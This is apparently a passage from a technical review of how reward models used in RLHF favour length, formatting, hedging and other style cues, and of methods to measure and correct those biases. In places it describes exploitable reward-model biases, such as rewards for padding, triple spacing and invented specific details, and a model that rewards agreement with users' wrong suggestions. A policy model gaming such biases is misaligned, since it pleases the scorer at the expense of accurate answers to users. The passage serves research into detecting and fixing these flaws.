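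Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also give an example in which quality depends on how far an answer is from an ideal level of conciseness, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing. Extra words then improve an answer that is too short but worsen one that is too long. Subtracting a fixed amount per word will therefore be wrong for some answers, even if the amount is right on average.

Edits that change one feature at a time can supply some of the missing information. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) describes using pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. In the example of 1,000 votes, suppose people compared each answer with a padded version of it. The padded versions should win about 600 times if voters simply lean towards length, but no more than 500 times if they care only about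 quality.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices with human votes on edited pairs of answers. For each of five features, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate that feature, and three people judged each pair. The models' choices differed from the human majority's least often on lists and substantially more often on padding. With the content held roughly constant, people shared the models' preference for lists much more than their preference for extra words.

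Correctness labels show when a long answer won despite being wrong, but they can't show how much explanation a reader needed. Users can state that themselves. If a user asks for one sentence, that is the right length for that prompt. Developers could also estimate experts' and non-experts' preferences separately if they knew which voters were experts.

### If voters like the style

One objection to correcting for style is that a reward model is supposed to predict voters' choices. If people find a list easier to use, a bonus for lists reflects something they value. Bharadwaj and colleagues take a version of this view. They say a good reward model should prefer the edited version of an answer about as often as people do, which need not be half the time.

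The reward models already favoured lists about as often as people did, so when the team trained them against lists, disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The same kind of training against padding reduced disagreement by 3.4 percentage points.

Requiring a reward model to match people's rate can make an accurate model appear biased. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of preferring the list in any given pair. The majority of three voters will then favour the list in about 65% of pairs, but a reward model that predicts the 60% chance perfectly will favour it in every pair, as with length in the earlier example.

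The main reply to the objection is that people don't always stand by their votes once they examine the answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians on medical answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. In many cases, the preferred answer scored no higher on these criteria than the one it beat. If a clinician preferred the answer they had rated as less accurate, their own two judgements conflict, and we can doubt the vote without imposing an outside standard.

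The team also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer, so this doesn't mean that style outweighed substance. The team also fitted the two groups separately, so both could get credit for features that usually occur together.

Elhassan and colleagues used the ratings to adjust their ranking of the language models. They reversed a vote whenever a clinician had rated the losing answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness. A vote for the clearer of two equally accurate and harmless answers stands, so the method keeps some preferences for style and overrides others. But the rule ignores the size of the difference in ratings, so an answer that is far more accurate than its rival but slightly less harmless also loses its vote.

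## How is reliance on length and style measured?

Developers need to know how strongly a reward model's scores depend on length and style, before and after a correction. The quickest way to measure this is to score a fixed set of answers, which doesn't require training a policy. Tests of this kind differ in what they hold constant, so the same reward model can appear to favour long answers in one test and penalise them in another.

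### Correlation between score and length

The simplest measure of reliance on length is the correlation between scores and word counts. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the two follow a straight line. An analyst can pool the answers to all prompts and compute a single correlation, or compute one for each prompt and average the results. The table shows two invented reward models for which these methods give different results.

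| Prompt | Words | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gardening | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gardening | 300 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tax | 500 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Tax | 600 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Tax | 700 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Pooled correlation** | | **0** | **0.76** |
| **Average within-prompt correlation** | | **1** | **0** |

Model A adds 0.3 points per 100 words on both prompts, so best-of-N would always return the longest answer. Its pooled correlation is zero only because the tax answers, which are longer, have lower scores overall. Model B's scores show no trend with length on either prompt. Its pooled correlation is high because the tax answers are longer and have higher scores overall.

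The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for selecting answers or training a policy, because both compare answers to the same prompt. The pooled correlation also depends on the overall level of each prompt's scores, which votes can't determine. Adding 0.8 to all of model A's tax scores would raise its pooled correlation from 0 to 0.96 without changing any predicted vote.

Fein and colleagues found the same disagreement in real reward models. They drew 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and scored them with five reward models. They then applied a length correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits one relation between score and length across all prompts. The average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the five models, the within-prompt correlation changed from positive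 to negative, meaning that longer answers tended to score lower after the correction.

Even the within-prompt correlation doesn't measure how much scores change with length. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give the same correlation with length as scores of 2, 5 and 8, although the gaps that drive reinforcement learning are ten times larger in the second set. Like a fitted line, a correlation also doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

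### RM-Bench

A test that separates style from correctness needs right and wrong answers in the same range of styles. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides such answers for about 1,300 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For the chat prompts, the team had GPT-4o insert factual errors into right answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For maths and code, the team used known solutions and automatic tests to identify which of GPT-4o's attempts were right.

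GPT-4o's usual answers were long and used Markdown formatting, such as headers, lists and bold text. The team had the model remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. Each prompt has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, giving nine pairings, which fall into three splits.

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed, plain | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
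|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The score on each split is the percentage of pairings in which the reward model rates the right answer higher. A reward model that responded only to correctness would score equally well on all three splits. One that always favoured the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

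The paper gives an example of a failure on Hard pairings. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

In 2024 the leading reward model scored below chance on Hard. Its successor, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was trained on 26 million curated pairs and scores far higher. The later results in the table come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

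| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, leader in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Highest scorer in the 2026 comparison | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

Newer reward models that work through written criteria before judging have come close to these results. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5 for its best version, against 92.8 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scores within 1.1 points of a Skywork model on all three splits.

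SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, which means it favoured the plainer style. A good Hard score alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model ignores style. The gap between Easy and Hard is more informative, but a model with a small gap can still favour one style. If right answers lead by five points on average, a two-point bonus for Markdown will rarely change which answer wins, so it will barely affect the Easy and Hard scores. The same bonus would decide most comparisons between two answers of similar quality, which are common when a policy produces many answers to one prompt.

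The average over the three splits can stay almost the same while the reliance on style changes a lot. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted a reward model's training pairs to raise its Hard score and lower its Easy score. Hard rose from 42.4 to 56.6 and Easy fell from 87.6 to 73.6, while the average moved only from 66.9 to 66.4. We would expect Easy to fall when a reward model stops getting pairs right for the wrong reason, such as choosing an answer for its length when voters also preferred the longer one.

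RM-Bench's main weakness is that its styles also differ in content. The concise versions are summaries, which in chat shorten the right answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40. On Hard pairings, a 40-token right answer is compared with a wrong one of 406 or 489 tokens, which may contain much correct information besides its error. A reward model that scores the long answer higher is still making a mistake, but the cause may be the extra information rather than the extra length.

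Stripping out the Markdown also shortened the maths answers from 720 tokens to 500, so maths pairs that differ in Markdown don't isolate the effect of formatting. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the right ones in the same style, so even the Normal split slightly favours a model that scores longer answers lower. Because GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, the results may not carry over to answers written by people.

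### Pairs that differ in one cue

Style-swapped pairs are meant to keep the content fixed and change a single cue. But a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also tidy its grammar or alter its tone, and the reward model may respond to those changes instead. To address this, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer twice, a method they took from earlier work by Reber and colleagues. GPT-4o first exaggerated the feature, for example by making the answer longer, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in the pair are therefore GPT-4o rewrites, so any changes it makes whenever it rewrites text should cancel out.

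The questions about length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For most features, three paid online workers in the United States and Britain judged each pair and could call a tie. The pairs on vagueness used research questions about language processing, which most workers couldn't have assessed, so three of the researchers judged those. Their votes are weaker evidence than the workers' because they knew what the study was testing.

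The study reports two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher:

skew = (1/N) · Σ 1[r(exaggerated) > r(plain)].

Here N is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of the human judges choose differently:

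miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |1[r(exaggerated) > r(plain)] − h|,

where h is 1 if the majority preferred the exaggerated version and 0 if it did not. The table gives averages for four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset.

| Feature | Skew of the reward models | Share of pairs in which people preferred the exaggerated version | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26–44% |
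| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

The range for length is inferred from the other rates and the study's average of 39.4% across five features, the fifth of which is flattery.

Skew should be compared with how often people choose the same version, not with 50%. People chose the version with more jargon only a fifth of the time, so the reward models, which chose it slightly less than half the time, favoured jargon more than people did. Matching people's overall rate isn't enough either, because a model can choose that version on different pairs. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but for this reason they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs.

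Some of the disagreement is noise in the human votes. The study's agreement figures imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a clear majority, which is no more than we would expect if they had chosen at random. A reward model could disagree with many of those majorities without being wrong about which answer was better. The judges were unanimous much more often about lists (roughly two pairs in five) and vagueness (more than half).

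With only 100 pairs per feature, small changes are also hard to detect. For example, miscalibration fell by 3.4 points after training against padding, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. The increase for lists is uncertain too, but the drop of about 23 points for vagueness is large enough to detect.

Rewriting an answer twice doesn't prevent its content from changing. In the study's example, the plain answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The lengthened version adds examples such as jogging and cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day, and a link between stress and cortisol. Some readers would find those details useful. For vagueness, the researchers deliberately change the content by instructing GPT-4o to replace a broad survey of the topic with more depth on one aspect.

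### Long right answers against short wrong ones

The maths test by Fein and colleagues, described in the previous section, needs no human votes. Each problem comes from the GSM8K dataset and has a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change in points |
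|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

Nearly all of the older model's success with verbose answers came from their length, while the four newer models are biased towards shorter answers. The Allen Institute's model scored the wrong answer higher in 19% of pairs when the correct answer was concise and in 44% when it was verbose. All four newer models still chose the correct answer more often than not, but padding the correct answer made them choose a short wrong one substantially more often.

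The Llama version of Skywork-V2 is the same reward model that scored 97.0 on Easy and 86.5 on Hard in RM-Bench. It did better there when the right answer had the more elaborate style, but on the maths problems it did worse in that case. The most likely explanation is that the extra words in the longer answers differ between the two tests. RM-Bench's long answers are the originals and its short ones are summaries, so the extra words add information. In the maths test, the short solution is the original and the extra words are mostly padding.

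Correlations between score and length on natural answers can also mislead. For the Allen Institute's model, Fein and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.37 when they pooled the answers in RewardBench 2, a general test of accuracy, but a slightly negative within-prompt correlation of −0.06 on AlpacaEval. A developer who saw only the first figure would conclude that the model rewarded length too much, and might subtract points from long answers even though the model already penalises padding too heavily.

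The maths test also has limitations. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the verbose solutions after being instructed to at least double the length and keep the same answer. If it made mistakes in the added explanation, a reward model that gave lower scores for those mistakes would appear to penalise length. The set has no verbose wrong answers, so the test can't measure whether padding lowers a wrong answer's score as much as a right one's.

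### Searching for biases nobody has named

All these tests require someone to choose the cue in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had language models propose the cues, and tested the Llama version of Skywork-V2. They chose 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests for opinions on politics, and generated user prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

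The search then ran in rounds:

1. A language model looked at scored answers to the same prompt and suggested features that were more common among the high-scoring ones.
2. Another model added each feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scored both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which was better.
4. The features that the reward model favoured most and Claude liked least went through to the next round, along with new variations on them.

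The researchers call the average change in score the bias strength:

R(A) = average of r(x, answer with feature A) − r(x, answer without it).

This measures reliance in points, whereas skew only counts how often the score goes up. A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero and Claude prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. After five rounds and a check by hand, the search had produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics. Ten met both conditions on new prompts by more than chance would explain.

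Strangely, putting three spaces between words could raise the score. A typo in one of the sampled answers led the search to test spelling mistakes. These lowered the score by 0.40 points on average, and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, but Claude preferred the triple-spaced answer only 3% of the time. These figures come from small batches of political prompts. The spacing effect also appeared on most, but not all, topics that called for conversational text.

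Another candidate bias, found with questions about plausible but fictitious events, was towards unsourced quotations attributed to a named official. Suspecting a more general problem, the researchers tested answers containing specific invented details about the event. These scored 2.52 points higher on average than the same answers without the inventions, but Claude preferred them in only 16% of cases. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of that size corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred. A length correction would not address this bias, which could easily do more harm than padding.

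Before starting the search, the team checked seven formatting features studied in earlier work. On a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold text, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists. A single figure for reliance on lists would therefore have hidden the strong preference on how-to requests, where a list may well be the better format.

The team took more precautions against careless rewriting than most. Three models from different companies did the final rewrites, which had broadly similar effects on the score across models. GPT-5 mini rated most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for differing only in the intended feature. Some features were harder to add. When told to write long, multi-sentence bullet points, the rewriters did so only 77% of the time.

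The search can still miss biases. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the first step found them most reliably if some of the sampled answers had the feature and others lacked it. That step can't suggest a feature that never appears in the sample, although later variations may introduce it, as happened with the triple spaces. The search also uses Claude in place of human judges and discards any feature that Claude rates as highly as the reward model does. If both overrate confident language, for example, the search won't report it. A policy won't necessarily learn to exploit a bias in the reward model, since it may never write triple-spaced text, for example, for the reward model to score.

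### Checking that accuracy survives

A correction could pass several of these tests even if it ruined the reward model, because random scores have no correlation with length and no gap between Easy and Hard. Researchers therefore also measure accuracy on a general set of answers before and after the correction.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is now a widely used benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users and not previously published. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one right answer out of four highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. A sixth group, called Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Here the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by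 a margin larger than the spread among the right answers.

The original RewardBench, which Bharadwaj and colleagues used to check their correction, is a weaker safeguard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 reward models and found that raising RewardBench scores from about 80% to over 90% didn't consistently improve results on seven newer tests. In RewardBench 2's own results, leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original, which leaves more room for a loss of accuracy to show.

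Results from different studies are hard to compare. The Llama version of Skywork-V2 scores 84.1% in Malik and colleagues' table and 89.4% in Fein and colleagues' results, so a before-and-after comparison should come from a single study. The size of the accuracy loss that researchers will tolerate also matters. Fein and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, which is about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The average losses they found were 0.8 points or less.

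RewardBench 2 doesn't control for style, so a style cue can raise or lower a reward model's accuracy on it. It is most useful alongside a test that does. In a second version of their reweighting, Wang, Donoway and Murfet set separate targets for each type of prompt in RM-Bench. The reward model's average on RM-Bench rose from 66.9 to 68.6, with a gain of 10.2 points on Hard, but its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4% to 73.1%. RewardBench 2 is the more independent test because they had used RM-Bench to choose the training weights.

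## Can the scores of a finished reward model be corrected?

A developer who finds that a reward model rewards length too much can often correct its scores without retraining it. The simplest corrections need only the scores and the text of the answers. Others change the model's internal activations as it processes an answer. These require a copy of the model, but they can correct for features that are hard to count, such as hedging.

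### A fixed penalty for length

A common correction charges every answer the same price per character:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α · |y|,

where |y| is the number of characters in the answer. Developers often set α to 0.001, which takes off one point per 1,000 characters, or about 0.6 points per 100 English words. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried this on 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Their scores on the benchmark rose by 2.2 points on average, with a best gain of 6.0 and a worst loss of 1.8.

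Using a single value of α assumes that every reward model over-rewards length at the same rate, but reward models score on very different scales. The scores of one model in the study, Eurus-RM-7B, run from roughly −1,000 to 1,000, so a penalty of a point or two left the rank correlation between its scores and length at 0.31. The penalty moved another model's correlation from almost zero (−0.04) to −0.30.

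The right size for the length penalty also depends on how much the answers differ in length. On RewardBench, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, so the penalty usually changes a comparison by less than 0.6 points. On AlpacaEval, where the answers come from many different chatbots, fewer than 40% of pairs are that close in length. In a ranking of 184 chatbots on AlpacaEval prompts using the reward model InternLM2-7B, the penalty lowered the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.905 to 0.641.

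Standardising each model's scores before applying the penalty solves the scale problem, and raised the average gain on RewardBench from 2.2 to 2.75 points. It doesn't help with a model that already scores padded answers too low, as the newer models did in the maths test by Fein and colleagues, because any positive α would make that bias worse.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang and colleagues replace the fixed price with a curve estimated from the reward model's own scores:

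corrected score = r(x, y) − r̂(|y|),

where r̂(|y|) is the typical score of answers of about that length. They estimate it by locally weighted regression, which works as follows for each answer:

1. Take the answers closest to it in length. The size of this group is a fixed share of the whole set, such as a third.
2. Give each one the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length and D is the distance of the farthest answer in the group.
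3. Fit a straight line through the weighted scores and read off its value at the answer's own length.
4. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the line.

Here are seven invented answers, with groups of five and without step 4.

| Words | Score | Weight in the fit at 300 words | Weight in the fit at 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.67 | – |
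| 300 | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 600 | 2.6 | – | 0.67 |
| 700 | 2.5 | – | 0 |

Because the neighbours lie evenly on both sides, the line's value at 300 words is the weighted average, (0.67 × 1.0 + 2.1 + 0.67 × 2.0)/2.34 = 1.76. At 500 words it is 2.34. The 300-word answer is 0.34 above the typical score for its length and the 500-word answer only 0.06 above, so the shorter answer now ranks higher, although its original score was 0.3 points lower. The curve also flattens, rising by 0.39 between 300 and 400 words and by 0.20 between 400 and 500, which no single slope could match.

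Each answer in this tiny set supplies 43% of the weight in its own fit, so the method subtracts part of the answer's own merit. With hundreds of answers, that share is negligible. The method needs only scored answers, not votes or labels. It also doesn't need adjusting to a model's scale, because multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the curve by 1,000 too. About 150 pairs were enough to raise accuracy by 2.4 points, and correcting 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor. The method brought the correlation for Eurus-RM-7B from 0.31 to −0.01.

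Across the 33 reward models, the regression raised RewardBench scores by 2.9 points on average, or 3.1 when the team applied the fixed penalty first. No model lost more than about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, compared with 0.21 under the penalty alone. The method also made the scores harder to inflate by asking for longer answers. The researchers told five chatbots to answer normally, concisely or verbosely, and measured how much their win rates varied. For FsfairX, this variation fell from 30% to 10%.

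All this depends on an assumption about quality:

E[true quality of answer 1 − true quality of answer 2 | both lengths] = 0.

The subtraction is valid only if longer answers are, on average, no better or worse than shorter ones. If they are better, it removes some of the credit they deserve, as would any correction designed to bring the overall correlation between score and length to zero.

RewardBench breaks the assumption in the other direction, which makes the method look better than it is. A program that always picked the shorter answer would score 60% on it, and 90% on its section of difficult chat prompts. Some of the three-point gain therefore comes from the benchmark's correct answers tending to be shorter. Subtracting 1.4 times the curve, which deliberately favours short answers, raised the average gain from 2.9 to 3.1 points. In ordinary use, a developer could multiply the curve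 by a number below one to leave long answers some of their advantage.

Shinoda and colleagues tested both length corrections on RM-Bench, where a reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three splits.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters), uncorrected | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
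| GRM, regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

The researchers treat the losses on Easy as a drawback of the regression. That seems too harsh for GRM, since its three splits end up within about three points of each other and Normal barely changes. The regression clearly overcorrected FsfairX, turning a 39-point advantage for the more elaborate style into a 20-point advantage for the plainer one. This is probably because one curve covers all prompts. The curve picks up differences in score between prompts as well as between answers, so it can be too steep for the answers to any one prompt. Fein and colleagues' finding that correlations remained within prompts after the regression fits this explanation.

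The same regression can correct for other cues that a program can count. Using the number of headers, lists and bold passages instead of length raised RewardBench scores by 1.9 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised them by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two cues overlap and that their distance measure wrongly treats the cues as equally important.

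### Removing a direction from the network

Fein and colleagues correct the score inside the reward model. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. The last layer's list, h, summarises the prompt and answer, and the network converts it into the score, usually by a weighted sum. If verbose answers tend to shift h in a particular direction, removing that direction from h should remove the influence of verbosity on the score.

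To find the direction, the researchers ran pairs of verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems through the reward model. They subtracted the average h of the concise solutions from the average h of the verbose ones, and scaled the result to length one. Calling this direction p, the correction is

h′ = h − α (p · h) p.

The product p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α = 1 removes all of it.

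Suppose h has only two numbers and p is (0.6, 0.8). A concise answer has h = (2, 1), and a padded version has h = (3.2, 2.6), which is two units further along p. If the score is the first number plus half the second, the concise answer scores 2.5 and the padded one scores 4.5. Removing p changes h to (0.8, −0.6) for both answers, so both score 0.5.

When the score is a weighted sum with weights w, the correction amounts to

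corrected score = r − α (w · p)(p · h).

This has the same form as subtracting a coefficient times a word count, but the network's internal signal of verbosity replaces the count, and the coefficient, w · p, comes from the network's weights. If a reward model penalises verbosity, w · p is negative and verbose answers gain points. The method can therefore correct a bias in either direction, as the results on the maths problems show. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the model scored the correct solution above a wrong one.

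| Reward model | Concise correct: before → after | Verbose correct: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

For the Allen Institute's model, the gap between concise and verbose solutions shrank from 25 points to 6. DeBERTa's gap nearly vanished too, but without the effect of length, its scores didn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The Llama version of Skywork-V2 did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

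The direction came only from maths, yet it also affected scores on RewardBench 2, where the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the Allen Institute's model, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44, as we would expect when a correction stops penalising long answers. That model's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, the largest loss among the four newer models.

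The method assumes that one direction captures the cue and carries little information about quality. To check the first assumption, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using h. For the Allen Institute's model, the classifier separated them almost perfectly before a single direction was removed and did no better than chance afterwards. For the smallest Skywork model, the classifier still did well above chance after the removal, so that model represents length in more than one direction.

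The bias against hedging was also fairly easy to remove. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the five models' accuracy by 23 points on average. After a correction for hedging, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The corrected models' preference for direct or hedged wording also depended more sensibly on whether they could identify the correct answer. On questions from 57 academic subjects, the Llama version of Skywork-V2 had preferred the direct wording of a correct answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. After the correction, it preferred the direct wording 65% of the time when it could and 34% when it couldn't.

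For one Skywork model, this correction also shrank the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In reinforcement learning, the smaller gaps act much like a fourfold increase in β, so a developer would have to rescale the scores or adjust β.

The method failed when applied to agreement with the user. The prompts included the user's own suggested answer, right or wrong, and the researchers removed the direction that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. They tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version of Skywork-V2 on a varied set of reasoning questions. On questions where it could otherwise pick the right answer, the share of wrong suggestions it followed fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it would otherwise get wrong, the share of correct suggestions it followed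 also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, and the network seems to represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way, so removing the direction reduced both.

### Suppressing formatting features

Activations are hard to edit precisely because each number usually reflects many properties of the text. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, first break them down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network with two parts: an encoder that turns the activations h into a much longer list of features f, and a decoder that rebuilds h from f. A standard training objective is to minimise

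‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total size of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Because few features are active at once, each tends to respond to something recognisable. One feature in the study responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

Training such an autoencoder is expensive, but researchers have published ready-made ones for some language models. The team used a set for Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which its six main reward models were built. In each layer, it expands 4,096 activations into 131,072 features. The correction has three steps:

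1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers with Markdown formatting and a copy of each in the same words without it.
2. For each feature, the researchers measure how much more active it is on the formatted version. They favour features with a large and consistent difference, and select the top ten across the first ten layers.
3. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they set those ten features to zero, rebuild the activations and let the rest of the network run as usual.

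They stop at the tenth layer because the autoencoders, which come from the original language model, reconstruct the reward models' later activations poorly. Most of the formatting features were in the second to fourth layers anyway.

On RM-Bench, the correction raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on Hard and lowered it by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The average gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 42 points to about 30. Much of the remaining gap may come from length, since RM-Bench's plain answers include short summaries and the ten features concern Markdown. Results were similar for a reward model built from Gemma, a Google language model. Its accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8% on Hard and stayed the same on Normal.

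The team also tested the method on politeness, using 200 pairs of maths and code answers. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The drop was only nine pairs, so the test shows that the method can work on another cue but gives only a rough idea of how well.

Sun and colleagues argue that the sparse features are essential. When they instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. But Fein and colleagues also start from an average difference in activations, and their method loses little accuracy. Sun and colleagues' comparison subtracts the same amount from every answer, whether or not it contains any Markdown, and does so in several layers. Fein and colleagues'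 projection removes from each answer only as much of the direction as its activations contain, and only at the end. The comparison therefore shows that a crude way of editing activations fails, but it doesn't show that every method needs an autoencoder.

SteerRM has drawbacks. Rebuilding a layer's activations changes the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average in the layers used, even when no features are suppressed. Some features also mix format with subject matter. One responds to headers and code blocks in software documentation, so suppressing it could affect how the model judges technical content. Suppressing features chosen for one reward model can also make another less accurate. In the Tulu 3 reward model, suppressing features found in a Skywork model raised Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but cut Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and the overall average from 66.5% to 60.0%.

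### Fixing neurons at their usual values

Shinoda and colleagues call the correction in the autumn-leaves example CIRM. It works on individual neurons, each of which produces one activation, and covers five cues: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the prompt.

For each cue, the researchers compute the rank correlation between the cue and every neuron's activation on 500 examples from RewardBench. They select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations, and replace their activations with the median over those examples whenever the reward model scores an answer. If m* stands for these medians, the model compares two answers by

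r(x, y₁; m*) − r(x, y₂; m*).

In causal analysis, this is called a controlled direct effect, meaning the difference in score that remains when the selected neurons are held at the same values for both answers. But the neurons are still chosen by correlation, so one that is more active on long answers may be responding to how much they explain. Holding it constant would then remove information about quality.

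The number of neurons to fix differs by cue. The team used the 500 labelled examples to search for a good combination and settled on 1.7% of GRM's neurons and less than 0.1% of FsfairX's.

CIRM hardly affects either accuracy or reliance on style. On RewardBench, GRM's accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.1% and FsfairX's from 86.7% to 86.8%. On RM-Bench, GRM's Hard score rose by only 1.9 points, and FsfairX's fell by 0.8. When the researchers used FsfairX to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, the best answer was longer than the worst 63% of the time, both with and without the correction. For GRM the share fell from 55% to 52%. The researchers present the absence of a trade-off as the method's main advantage, but FsfairX was barely corrected, which they suggest is because too few of its neurons were fixed. In the autumn-leaves example, the false answer led by only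 0.016 points, so even a slight change could reverse the order.

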